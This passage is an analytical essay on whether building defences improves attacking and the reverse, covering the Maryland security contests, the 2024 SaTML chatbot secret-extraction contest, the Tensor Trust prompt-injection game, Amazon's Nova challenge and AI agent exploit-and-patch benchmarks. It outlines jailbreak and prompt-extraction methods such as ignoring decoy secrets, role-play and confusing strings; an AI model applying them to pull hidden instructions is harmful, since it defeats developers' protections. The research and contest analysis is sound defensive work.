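Every student in the New York class both defended and attacked, so there were no specialists to compare them with. In the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests, which researchers at the University of Maryland launched in 2014, teams could enter as builders, breakers or both. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) analysed three of these contests and found that breaking teams that had also built a working program found more security bugs in other teams' programs. Michael Hicks, the professor who devised the contest, took this as a reason to doubt that companies should leave security to separate experts. But nearly every breaking team had at least tried to build something, which makes the result much harder to interpret.

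### How the contests worked

The three contests took place in 2015 and 2016 and involved 156 teams. Most contestants had just finished a series of online security courses and had been programming for nine or ten years on average. The others were university students with less experience. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks.

The first contest asked for a secure log for an art gallery. One program had to record who entered and left each room, and another had to answer questions about those records, such as who was in the building. Both programs required a secret token. An attacker who could copy and alter the log file, but did not have the token, should be unable to read its contents or change them undetected. A sound solution encrypts the whole file and adds a check value, calculated with the token, that stops matching if anyone alters the file. Some teams protected each entry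 separately, which is faster but lets an attacker reorder the entries.

In the build phase, teams could use any programming language and any existing libraries. A program had to pass the required correctness tests to qualify. It earned 50 points for each of these, 25 for each optional test it passed, and up to 50 for each test of speed or file size. On the speed and size tests, the best program got 50 points, the worst got 0, and the rest were scored linearly between them. For example, if the fastest program took 2 seconds and the slowest took 10, one that took 4 seconds earned 50 × (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 37.5 points.

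In the break phase, teams received the source code of every qualifying program and looked for bugs. They had to prove each bug with a test that the organisers' software could run. For the gallery log, the organisers produced sample log files with each team's program and gave them to the breakers without the token. A team proved a breach of privacy by stating what a file contained. To prove tampering, it submitted an altered file that the program accepted and that caused it to answer questions incorrectly.

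A security failure was worth 100 points, a crash caused by faulty use of memory 50, and an ordinary bug 25. The breakers gained these points and the builders lost them. Each team had separate scores for building and breaking, with separate prizes, so a team could win at one while doing badly at the other.

In the fix phase, builders could repair the bugs that others had reported. If one repair dealt with several reports, the organisers counted those reports as a single bug. The builders then got some points back, and the breakers who had found that bug shared the points.

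In the second contest, which used the same rules, teams wrote software for a cash machine and a bank that exchanged messages over a network the attacker controlled. In the third, they built a database in which users could grant one another permission to read or change data.

### Builders found about four more security bugs

Parker and colleagues used linear regression to analyze how many security bugs each of 141 breaking teams found. This method estimates how much an outcome differs with one factor when the other factors in the calculation stay the same. The factors in the final calculation included which contest a team had entered, how many members it had and whether it had qualified as a builder.

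Teams that had qualified as builders found an average of 4.03 more security bugs than teams of the same size in the same contest that had not. Each extra team member was associated with about 1.2 more bugs, so qualifying as a builder was associated with roughly the same gain as having three more people.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 7.92, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about eight bugs. The p-value is 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parker and colleagues also tried every combination of the factors they had chosen and reported the one that best balanced accuracy against simplicity. Choosing a model this way tends to make p-values too small, and a slightly larger p-value here would have missed the threshold.

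Qualified builders also had higher total breaking scores, by 1,260 points, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.119). The interval runs from 316 points lower to 2,836 points higher, so a large advantage is still possible. Total scores include ordinary bugs, which supplied most of the points in the gallery contest. Both estimates favour the builders and both are imprecise, so the two results together do not show that building helps people find security bugs but not other bugs.

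The number of security bugs a team found also partly depends on how many programs it tested. In the first two contests, a team could claim at most one breach of privacy and one case of tampering against each program, however many flaws it found. In the database contest the limit was five, and the same test often worked on several programs. A team with more time or persistence could therefore raise its count without understanding security any better.

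### The comparison group

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper with the same title, covered only the gallery and cash machine contests and reported a larger difference. All of its teams are also in the later analysis, so the later paper is not an independent replication.

| Analysis | Breaking teams | Qualified as builders | Tried to build and failed | Did not try | Extra security bugs found by qualified builders |
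|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruef and colleagues | 108 | 93 | 12 | 3 | 5.43 (p = 0.012) |
| Parker and colleagues | 141 | 115 | 18 | 8 | 4.03 (p = 0.045) |

Only eight of the 141 teams specialized in attacking, and they did so only for the contest; their members may have built software for years. The analysis grouped these eight with the 18 teams that had tried to build a program and failed. The four-bug difference is therefore mostly between teams that could build a working program in two weeks and teams that could not.

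Teams that failed may have been weaker programmers, had less free time or lost interest, and any of these would also have led them to find fewer bugs. Parker and colleagues raise the first possibility and stress that their results are correlations. They tried adding years of programming experience and the number of programming languages a team knew, but the final calculation for security bugs includes neither. Both are only rough measures of ability, and they don't show how much time a team had.

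The comparison could also understate how useful building is. A team that worked on the gallery log for ten days and never finished had still thought about how to protect it. If that practice helps with breaking, the failed builders benefited too, and the gap between successful and failed builders would be smaller than the gap between builders and people who had never tried to build.

The database contest included five of the eight teams that had not tried to build. If building experience matters a lot, the gap should have been especially large there. But the overall estimate fell from 5.43 to 4.03 when Parker and colleagues added that contest, so its gap was probably smaller than in the first two. This result doesn't support the claim, though five teams are too few to settle it.

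Building their own program could plausibly have helped teams find security bugs in other teams' programs. The 34 teams that reported using automated tools to look for bugs did no better than the rest. Parker and colleagues explain that such tools mostly detect general errors such as crashes, whereas the security bugs in these contests came from poor designs or misused encryption. To find those, a team had to know what the program was supposed to guarantee, and a team that had written its own version had already spent two weeks on that question. But breakers might have learned as much by reading the specification carefully. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning some teams to skip the build phase and spend those two weeks studying the specification and common flaws.

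The analysis also records only whether a team qualified, not how well its program withstood attack, so it cannot show whether the best breakers were also the best builders. The New York study was meant to examine that question.

### Hicks's case against separate experts

In *Paper on Build It, Break It, Fix It Competition Sheds Light*, a 2016 news story from the University of Maryland institute UMIACS, Hicks said the security industry often imagines leaving a program's security to experts who did not build it. He thought the results suggested that this "may not be the most effective approach", because builders have insights into how a system may break that other people may lack.

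Hicks was speaking about the earlier analysis, in which only three of the 108 breaking teams had not tried to build, so the contest had hardly any of the breakers he was warning about.

A second problem is that the teams broke programs other people had written, so all of them were outsiders to the code they examined. If the successful builders did have an advantage, it came from having built something similar, and an outside expert who had built similar systems would presumably have it too. The result would then support asking security consultants what they have built, much as Schneier asks designers what they have broken, but it would not support letting developers check their own work. Developers may struggle to see the flaws in their own programs, as some of the New York students did when they failed to break their own faulty monitors.

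*Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), a later article that Hicks co-wrote, advises developers to get help from a security expert where they can. The builders had struggled most with security concepts, and the article argues that an expert's review could have caught many of the resulting flaws. This advice differs in emphasis from what Hicks said in 2016 but doesn't contradict it, since a company can have experts review a program without leaving security entirely to them.

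### Bugs that nobody repaired

Building came before breaking in these contests, so the main result concerns whether defenders become better attackers. The fix phase might have provided evidence about whether attackers become better defenders, since a team could have learned from spending two weeks attacking and then seeing how others broke its own program.

Builders' repairs dealt with fewer than half of the bug reports that the organisers' software had accepted: 23 per cent in the gallery contest, 38 per cent in the cash machine contest and 45 per cent in the database contest. Many teams repaired nothing, mostly those that had lost the most points to bugs. Parker and colleagues suspected that teams far behind the leaders saw no point in continuing, and that students on the online course stopped once they had enough points to pass. For the database contest they offered university teams prizes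 further down the ranking, but this did not lead to more repairs.

Teams with higher scores at the end of the break phase repaired a larger share of their bugs. So even if the teams that made repairs had ended up with much better programs, the reason could have been that they were stronger teams to begin with. The contest also ended with the repairs, so the teams never attacked the repaired programs.

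Parker and colleagues point to a similar contest, run on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which builders lost points for as long as a bug remained, which seems to have led teams to make repairs. Fulton and colleagues' 14 teams also made repairs, so they show better how teams respond to being attacked, though there were far fewer of them.

### What the builders got wrong

The programs show which kinds of defence the teams found difficult. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) examined 94 programs from four of the contests, including a small contest in 2014. Over six months, two researchers reviewed the code and the 866 successful attacks on it, and looked for flaws the teams had missed. They identified 182 separate flaws and sorted them by cause.

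| Cause of the flaw | Programs affected (of 94) | Flaws (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| The team did not attempt a protection it needed | 47 | 72 |
| The team attempted the protection but misunderstood it | 53 | 71 |
| The team made a programming slip | 20 | 39 |

The flaws in the top row come closest to showing how good the teams' threat models were. Teams usually remembered obvious protections such as encryption, and only three of the 52 gallery programs left the log unencrypted. But 16 had no check for tampering. Those teams had considered an attacker who could read the log but overlooked one who could alter it, even though the task sheet described such an attacker. Encryption hides what a file contains, and many people assume that it also prevents changes.

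Teams that did try to add a protection usually chose a suitable method but used it wrongly. One team picked a database library that automatically checked for tampering, then turned the check off. Others used a fixed value where the encryption method needed an unpredictable one.

The breaking teams exploited 38 of the 39 slips, but only 71 per cent of the flaws that came from a missing or misunderstood protection. The researchers found 42 flaws that no team had reported, although an average of 27 teams had taken part in each contest. Some of these flaws were easy to see but hard to exploit. One gallery log, for instance, had no check for tampering, but its format meant that almost any change would have made it unreadable, so an attacker might have needed a great many attempts.

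Another possible reason is that breakers have the same blind spots as builders. A team that does not know a log needs a check for tampering will leave the check out of its own program, and may not look for it in other teams' programs. To test this, researchers would have to compare the protections each team left out with the flaws it found in other programs. If teams tended to overlook the same protections in both, practice at attacking would mostly strengthen people's understanding of threats they already know about.

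Some of the choices associated with fewer flaws had no obvious connection to attacking. Teams that kept their security checks in one place made about a third as many mistakes as teams that repeated them throughout the program. One team wrote four copies of its permission checks and, when it noticed an error, corrected only one. Parker and colleagues found that the odds of containing a reported security bug were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++, where programmers must manage memory themselves, as for programs in languages such as Java and Go. Developers could learn about both risks from a page of advice.

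But advice did not always work. Many of the teams had just taken courses that covered every protection they needed, and most of those teams still got the less obvious ones wrong. Votipka and colleagues found no link between the flaws in a program and its team's earlier security training or years of experience. In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course*, Elder, Shu and colleagues (2021) call the evidence on training mixed, because Ruef and colleagues found that teams from the online course did better. However, that advantage was in the score for working, fast programs, before anyone had attacked them, and it disappeared when Parker and colleagues added the database contest.

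This weakens the idea that defenders only need to be told about attacks. Votipka and colleagues suggest people may need to practise using protections and get feedback on their errors, as they do in these contests. Like Hooshangi and colleagues, they propose studying how well participants do when they compete a second time.

### What hackers and testers know

In earlier interviews, Daniel Votipka had compared software testers, who check that programs work properly, with hackers who have the owners' permission to look for security flaws. Testers have some of the inside knowledge that Hicks valued, while the hackers resemble the outside experts he had doubts about.

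In his doctoral dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) reports that the two groups search for flaws in the same way but draw on different ranges of security experience. The hackers had met more kinds of flaw, which gave them more ideas about what might be wrong. Elder and colleagues, summarising the interviews, add that these differences in knowledge led the groups to different results. Votipka concludes that anyone who wants to find flaws needs to have seen many kinds and understood them in depth.

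He also considers how a search depends on knowledge of the system and on access to its developers and development records. A company's own testers would normally have the advantage here, because they can ask a developer why a check is missing, while an outsider has to work it out from the program.

If so, a company that relied only on outside hackers would lose its staff's knowledge of the system, and one that relied only on its staff would miss kinds of flaws they had never seen. The interviews cannot show which loss is worse, because they record how people described their work, not how many flaws each group found in the same program. They also don't show how the hackers' experience would affect software they designed themselves, since both groups were looking for flaws in other people's software.

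## The 2024 contest on protecting and extracting a chatbot's secret

In early 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, Microsoft and several other institutions ran a contest similar to Maryland's, but with chatbots instead of ordinary programs. Teams competed at protecting a chatbot's secret and at extracting it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers broke every defence at least once and that two teams won prizes for both defending and attacking. This overlap suggests that the two skills go together, but one of those teams won its defence prize only on a tie-break.

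### How the contest worked

Developers give a chatbot instructions in a system prompt, text that comes before the user's first message in the language model's input. In this contest, held for SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, the system prompt contained a random six-character string of letters and digits, and defenders had to stop the model from revealing it. This is hard because language models do not reliably follow a developer's instructions over a user's, so users can often get a model to disclose what its developer told it to hide.

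Each team had to write extra instructions for the system prompt. It could also add a program that altered or blocked the model's replies, and instructions for a language model to edit them in a second pass. Each of these three protections could be at most 512 characters long. Teams could defend OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 or both.

Defences were due on 24 January 2024. Three days later the organisers opened them for practice, and attackers could chat with every defended model as often as they liked. Scored attacks ran from 4 February to 3 March. Teams could enter either phase or both, but they could not change a defence once practice began. The contest's website, SaTML 2024 LLM CTF, explains that in real security, defenders have to prepare in advance while attackers can adapt to whatever they find.

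Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44. Sixty-five teams attacked, and 35 of them broke at least one defence. The attackers held 137,063 chats, and 5,461 of them, or 4 per cent, produced a secret. This low rate makes the defences look stronger than they were, because attackers could keep trying and a single success was enough to break a defence.

### Scoring and the test of usefulness

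The organisers tested each defended model on questions from two standard sets of exam-style problems, to rule out chatbots that kept the secret by refusing every request. They also read the defences and held ordinary conversations with the models. They disqualified any defence that made the model much less useful, for instance by cutting its answers very short. The thresholds were lenient, and a defence that passed gained nothing from being more useful.

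The organisers then ranked the defences by how many teams had broken them. Each defence began with a value of 1 and lost 15 per cent of its current value whenever another team extracted its secret. If a team had defended both models, its better result counted.

For each secret, an attacking team started from 1,050 points, lost 50 for every chat it used, and gained a bonus of up to 200 for being among the first to succeed. The organisers multiplied the total by the defence's value, so secrets that few teams could extract were worth the most. For example, a team that broke a defence first and needed three chats would earn (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795 points if one other team also broke it.

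This system rewards time and persistence as well as skill. According to the organisers' announcement of the results, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), the winning attack team, WreckTheLine, had prepared well during the practice period and broke more than 30 defences on the first day. A team named after the shrugging emoticon took second place with a huge effort in the last 24 hours.

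### Two teams won prizes in both roles

There were three prizes for each role, and four teams shared them.

| Team | Defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hestia | 1st (three successful attacks on its two defences combined) | 3rd (broke 42 defences) |
| RSLLM | 2nd (five teams broke its best defence) | No prize |
| WreckTheLine | 3rd (six teams broke its best defence) | 1st (broke 42 defences) |
| Shrugging emoticon | No prize | 2nd (broke 41 defences) |

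Hestia and WreckTheLine each broke every defence except their own two. Luck alone would rarely produce such an overlap between the defence and attack winners. If all three prize-winning defence teams were among the 35 teams that broke something, and the organisers had picked the three attack winners from those 35 at random, two or more of the defence winners would also have won attack prizes in about 1.5 per cent of draws.

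But WreckTheLine nearly missed its defence prize. Six teams, including WreckTheLine, had also broken the defence of a team called FZI, which lost third place on the tie-break. WreckTheLine could not score against its own defence, so that defence did not face the strongest attackers in the contest. If FZI had won the tie, Hestia would have been the only team with prizes in both roles, and about 24 per cent of the draws would have an overlap of at least one team.

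Even a larger overlap could be a selection effect, since able teams with plenty of time would do well in both phases. Repossi's less successful entry also fits this explanation. In *SaTML 2024 LLM CTF Write-up* (2024), he describes entering both phases alone. His defence came 14th of 24, and he broke 14 of the 43 defences open to him. He writes that he spent too little time on either phase and would have tried several other kinds of attack with more time and a team.

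The choice of model also affected the defence ranking. Hestia's members noticed that six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following a defender's instructions. GPT-3.5 was also better at following an attacker's instructions to disguise the secret, whereas Llama 2 usually changed the secret only slightly, so a filter could still catch it.

The finding that every defence was broken depends heavily on one team, WreckTheLine. That team broke every defence except its own, so it must have made two of the three successful attacks on Hestia. Without WreckTheLine, one of Hestia's defences would have finished the contest unbroken, and people might have concluded that it was secure.

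### Defending the way everyone else does

Debenedetti and colleagues report that participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams would defend much as they had. For example, all three prize-winning defence teams put decoy secrets in the system prompt and wrote programs that searched the model's replies for the real secret, including some disguised versions of it.

This similarity should make attacking easier for a team that has already written a defence. The team knows from planting decoys that the first string a chatbot reveals may be false, and from writing a filter which disguises are hard to catch. WreckTheLine's attackers suspected decoys when the same strings kept appearing, and had the model disregard them until it revealed the real secret. Some of the best attacks in the New York class also exploited assumptions that many students had made in their own monitors. If writing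 a defence did help these teams, that would be transfer from defence to attack.

However, attackers could also learn about decoys during the practice period, without writing one. The paper does not compare teams that had submitted a defence with teams that only attacked. The published data include the team behind each defence and chat, so other researchers could make this comparison, though teams that chose to do both were probably keener to begin with. Part of the similarity also comes from the contest rules, which gave every team the same two models and the same limit of a few hundred characters.

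Similar thinking among contestants could also give them all the same blind spots, as may have happened in the Maryland contests. A badly flawed defence could survive because the attackers overlooked the same flaws as its author. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test for this, and their records could not include an attack that nobody tried. Outsiders with different backgrounds could attack the same 44 defences as a check.

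The contest showed that some defenders had overlooked how blocking a secret could help reveal it. Their filters behaved differently when a reply contained the real secret, so attackers could check a guess without using a scored attempt.

### Attacking before the deadline

As in the New York class, everyone finished their defenses before attacking anyone else's, so Hestia's and WreckTheLine's results can't show that attacking rivals makes people better defenders.

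Teams could, however, attack their own defences while writing them. RSLLM began with a simple defence, kept a growing list of attacks against it, and added instructions and filters as it went. The team found that warnings about specific tricks worked better than threats of consequences. RSLLM finished second, which suggests the method is good. But the paper does not report how much other teams tested their defences, or how well RSLLM would have done if it had read about the attacks instead of trying them.

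Repossi, who had entered a similar contest in 2023, also wrote his instructions to block the most common attacks he knew of. The main weakness of his defence was that it used only one decoy, which attackers identified during practice and then told the model to ignore. His filter also checked for several disguised forms of the secret, but not for the form he requested in one of his most successful attacks. Knowing how to attack had not led him to check his defence against everything he knew, and by the time he was attacking others he could no longer change it.

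### Tensor Trust: revising a defence after a break-in

Players of the online game Tensor Trust could change their defences whenever they liked. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes how the game worked. Each player had a virtual bank account and wrote instructions meant to make a language model output "access granted" only when someone entered the right code. Other players tried to get in with prompt injections, which are texts that get a model to ignore its instructions. A successful attacker took part of the account's balance, and the defender earned a little for each failed attack. A defence could go live only after the model accepted the owner's code, so a player could not win by making the model refuse everyone.

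Players can also read the full text of every attack on their account. The designers expected players to use this history to repair their defences and to copy attacks. Toyer and colleagues found that players did take strategies from attacks that had beaten them and combine them with their own. Over nine weeks, the most popular kind of attack changed from direct requests to role-play and then to unusual strings of characters that confused the model. When a whole community copies attacks this way, defenders get more practice against the currently popular kind than against others.

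Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured how players learned from the attacks they received, using 563,349 records from June 2023 to February 2024. They matched each attack a player received with up to five that the player had not received but that people were sending to similar accounts at about the same time. Of the attacks that had broken into their own accounts, players used 10.0 per cent against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03 per cent of the attacks they had not received. Players rarely copied attacks that had failed against them.

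Being attacked seems to have given players better attacks. Texts that players had received before first using them succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for texts they were the first to use. But being attacked led few defenders to start attacking. Only 77 of the 3,244 players who attacked others had received an attack before making their first, and most of the copying came from players who were already attacking often.

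Players also repaired their defences after break-ins. Owners returned within a week in only 27 per cent of cases, but when they did, they installed a changed defence 78 per cent of the time and used the attack, or a close variant, against someone else 45 per cent of the time.

To test whether the repairs worked, Chen and colleagues looked at later attacks with similar wording. They compared the success rate of these attacks before and after the repair, and subtracted any change in their success rate against other players over the same period. The success rate against the repaired defence fell by 24.5 percentage points more than it did against other players, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 13 to 36 points.

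The repairs seem to have worked best against attacks the player had already seen. When Chen and colleagues counted only exact repeats of the original attack, attack success fell by 47 points, but when they included more loosely similar texts, it fell by 17. The two figures are based on different break-ins, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that players partly learned to block a particular text. They did not test the repaired defences on held-out attacks of a different kind.

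Players chose when to repair, and attackers chose whether to return, so other differences between the periods may have affected the result. The result also rests on only 203 break-ins, and the owner had typically already attacked other players 443 times. Chen and colleagues do not compare such owners with people who only defended. At least 1,171 accounts were attacked but never attacked anyone, but many of their owners had probably lost interest in the game, which would make them a poor comparison group.

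Tensor Trust provides evidence that people defend better after seeing an attack succeed against them. This supports Shostack's view that defenders need information about attacks, but it doesn't show whether carrying out attacks adds anything. Some players tried the attack on their own account after a break-in. When they also changed their defence within the week, they usually changed it before trying the attack, so in those cases the test can't have prompted the change.

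### The Nova AI Challenge: separate attackers and defenders

Amazon assigned each team a single role in its 2025 contest for universities. Five teams built programs that attacked AI coding assistants, while five others tried to make such an assistant safe (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. Each of three tournaments before the finals had 5,000 conversations, with 200 between every attacker and every defender.

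Amazon penalised a loss of usefulness much more heavily than the SaTML organisers had. It measured each assistant's usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, with a maximum of 100, and calculated

defence score = percentage of attacks stopped × (usefulness / 100)⁴.

In the first tournament, one team stopped 87.1 per cent of attacks, the second-best rate, but its assistant kept only 74.66 per cent of its usefulness. The team's score was therefore 87.1 × 0.7466⁴ ≈ 27.1, and it came fourth. Amazon also reduced an attacking team's score if its successful attacks were too alike, which gave teams a reason to vary their methods.

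Many of the ten teams privately practised the role they weren't competing in, so they aren't the pure specialists that the SaTML paper lacks. At least four of the five defending teams attacked their own assistants or built automated attackers to do so. One attacking team built a defender to practise on, and another trained a stand-in for its opponents on data from earlier tournaments. These teams evidently thought they needed an opponent to practise against, but Sahai and colleagues do not report whether the teams that built one did better.

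Defenders also trained on attacks from earlier tournaments, so they could benefit from other teams' attack experience. *PurpCode* (2025), a later paper by one of the defending teams, tested its models on 1,000 of the attackers' conversations from the last tournament. Sahai and colleagues think this use of earlier attacks explains why the rankings changed so much between tournaments. The more successful an attacker had been, the more likely defenders were to train against its methods, and the weakest defenders had the most failures to learn from.

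Sahai and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the assistants became consistently safer with each tournament as they learned to resist attacks like those they had already met. Excluding technical failures, the defenders succeeded in an average of 69 per cent of conversations in the first tournament, 68 per cent in the second and 75 per cent in the third. Conversations in which an assistant helped with a cyberattack fell from 587 to 178, but those in which it wrote insecure code rose from 967 to 1,039.

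The attackers were changing too, and from the second tournament they had 200 practice conversations with each opponent. A defender could therefore improve a lot and still stop about the same share of attacks. To separate changes in the defenders from changes in the attackers, Amazon would have had to run the final assistants against the first tournament's attackers, and the first assistants against the final attackers.

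No team changed sides, so the published results cannot show whether a good attacking team would have built a good defence. Amazon kept the same division, with five teams on each side, for the contest's second year, according to its *Call for Proposals*.

### Contests with attackers only

In other contests on language models, participants only attack. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with eleven tasks, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that about 98 per cent of active players solved the first task and 34 per cent solved the last.

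The first of these percentages is less impressive than it looks, because Bozdemir and colleagues counted players as active only after they had solved at least one task. Of all 504 people who registered, 42 per cent solved the first task and 15 per cent solved the last. Some of the others may never have tried, so the success rate among people who attempted the first task lies between 42 per cent and the figure for active players.

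Bozdemir and colleagues' main lesson for defenders from these results is that attackers easily get round simple filters but have more trouble with several layers of protection. A developer can use that advice without having entered the contest. The study did not test whether the 72 players who solved all eleven tasks could protect a chatbot themselves.

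## AI agents that exploit and patch the same software

AI agents are easier to study than human contestants because researchers can give an agent the same flaw once to exploit and once to repair. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an agent can be good at one task and poor at the other, and that its tools can matter as much as the model it runs on. Giving an agent a finished attack can help it block that attack, but seems to help it much less in repairing the underlying flaw.

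### BountyBench

Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws in their software. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 software systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties ranging from $10 to $30,485.

The researchers set three tasks for each flaw. In the detect task, an agent searches a system without any hint about the flaw and must write an attack that works on the current version but fails on a repaired one. In the exploit task, it reads a description of the flaw and must carry out a particular attack. In the patch task, it reads a description of the flaw and must change the code so that the researchers' attack fails and the system still passes its tests.

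In one system, any user could delete another customer's project because the program never checked who owned it. The exploit task was to delete a specific project, and the patch task was to add the missing check. One agent added the check by inserting a single condition in one line.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts at every task. Three were commercial coding agents. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other two were OpenAI's Codex CLI running different models. The remaining five were copies of a simple agent the researchers built, each running a different model. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

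| Agent and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Simple agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Simple agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
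| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |

The agents rank very differently at exploiting and patching. Codex CLI with o4-mini came last at exploiting and tied for first at patching. Across all eight agents, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.12.

Among the five simple agents, the correlation between exploiting and patching is about 0.80, and the agents rank in nearly the same order on both tasks. Five agents are too few to be sure, but it looks as though, given the same tools, the generally more capable models did better at both. That would be a selection effect. The agents did the tasks separately, so they had no chance to learn patching from exploiting.

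The agents' tools explain much of the remaining gap between patch and exploit scores. The model o3 patched 35 per cent of the flaws when run in the simple agent and 90 per cent when run in Codex CLI, while its exploit score rose by only 10 points. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the coding tools' features for reading and editing files help more with repairs than with attacks. Codex CLI also refused to continue in 11 to 14 per cent of cases, typically on safety grounds. These refusals probably lowered its exploit score more than its patch score, so a low exploit score may partly reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of skill.

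### Why attack and repair rates are not on one scale

Zhang, Ji and colleagues describe the coding tools as more capable at defence because the tools patched about 90 per cent of the flaws and exploited between 32.5 and 57.5 per cent. But these percentages measure different tasks, and patching may have been easier, or the researchers may have marked it more leniently.

Suppose a server has four flaws. An attacking agent has a 30 per cent chance of exploiting each one, a defending agent has an 80 per cent chance of repairing each one, and all these chances are independent. The defender looks far better if we compare the two agents' success rates on each flaw separately.

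However, the attacker needs only one flaw, so it gets into an unrepaired server 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 per cent of the time. The defender repairs all four flaws only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent of the time, so the attacker now looks better. If the attacker arrives after the defender has finished, the chance that a given flaw remains and the attacker can exploit it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. The attacker then gets in 1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 22 per cent of the time, and the defender looks better again, although neither agent's skill has changed.

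Comparing two agents on the same task makes sense, but subtracting an agent's exploit score from its patch score does not show whether it is better at exploiting or patching.

### Fifteen-minute matches between agents

The definition of success made a similar difference in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a study of 23 attack-defence matches on the training site Hack The Box. Each team filled both roles with two specialist agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend.

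| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's server | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both, and the other team never broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Repairs were significantly more common than break-ins (p = 0.019). The defenders' success rate fell below the attackers' when a repair also had to leave the service running, but neither this measure nor the other stricter one differed significantly from the break-in rate. Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers' favour, so a large advantage for attackers is still possible.

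Many defenders lost availability by changing things unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings. The researchers sometimes had to redirect them.

The strictest measure, keeping the service fully available with no break-in, also depends heavily on the opponent. In the table of match results, 11 of the 21 teams that repaired nothing met this standard, compared with only 7 of the 25 teams that repaired something. Those 11 teams succeeded because they faced weak attackers and ran no risk of breaking their own service with a repair.

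Teams that broke in were slightly more likely to have repaired a flaw on their own server (8 of 13, compared with 17 of 33 teams that did not). A gap this small could easily be due to chance. Some servers may also have had obvious flaws that were easy both to exploit and to repair.

Rankings against human teams are also hard to compare. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. It finished in the top 3 per cent of a puzzle contest for high-school pupils, but sixth of nine in a regional contest where college teams defended systems without attacking any. The competitors in the regional contest were much stronger, but they also had to protect security cameras, which Claude did not.

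### Newer models

Later models score far higher. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real flaws in open-source programs. In the repair test, an agent received an input that crashed the program and the resulting crash report. In the full test, it received only the program and had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it, and then repair it. Each run could last up to 90 minutes and cost up to $10.

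| Model | Triggered a flaw (full test) | Repaired a supplied flaw (repair test) |
|---|---|---|
| *615 flaws* | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in Claude Code) | 18.1% | 77.4% |
| *920 flaws* | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 84.1% |

Among the older models, the one that triggered the most flaws was the worst at repairing them. Among the newer models, GPT-5.4 was the best at both. But the cost limit affected these rankings because Claude Opus is more expensive to run. Without the limit, Opus 4.6 triggered a flaw in 66.3 per cent of tasks, almost as many as GPT-5.4.

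Triggering a flaw is also only part of an attack. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), agents receive an input that already triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. An agent could do well on Shi and colleagues' test and badly on this one, so even two "attack" scores may measure different skills.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, finding and triggering a flaw was harder than repairing a known one. The EVMBench benchmark also scores agents on detecting, patching and exploiting flaws, in programs that handle money on a blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that EVMBench also identified discovery as the main obstacle.

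The most recent scores each combine finding flaws and patching them, so they do not show whether the best attackers and the best defenders are still different models. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), updated in November 2026, a model called Wonder scored 80.4 per cent, GPT-6 Sol 78.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 77.9 per cent.

### Repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge

If attacking a program helps an agent repair it, the benefit might come from carrying out the attack or just from having its result. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, offers some evidence. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched large open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The scored programs contained 63 flaws, most of them written for the contest.

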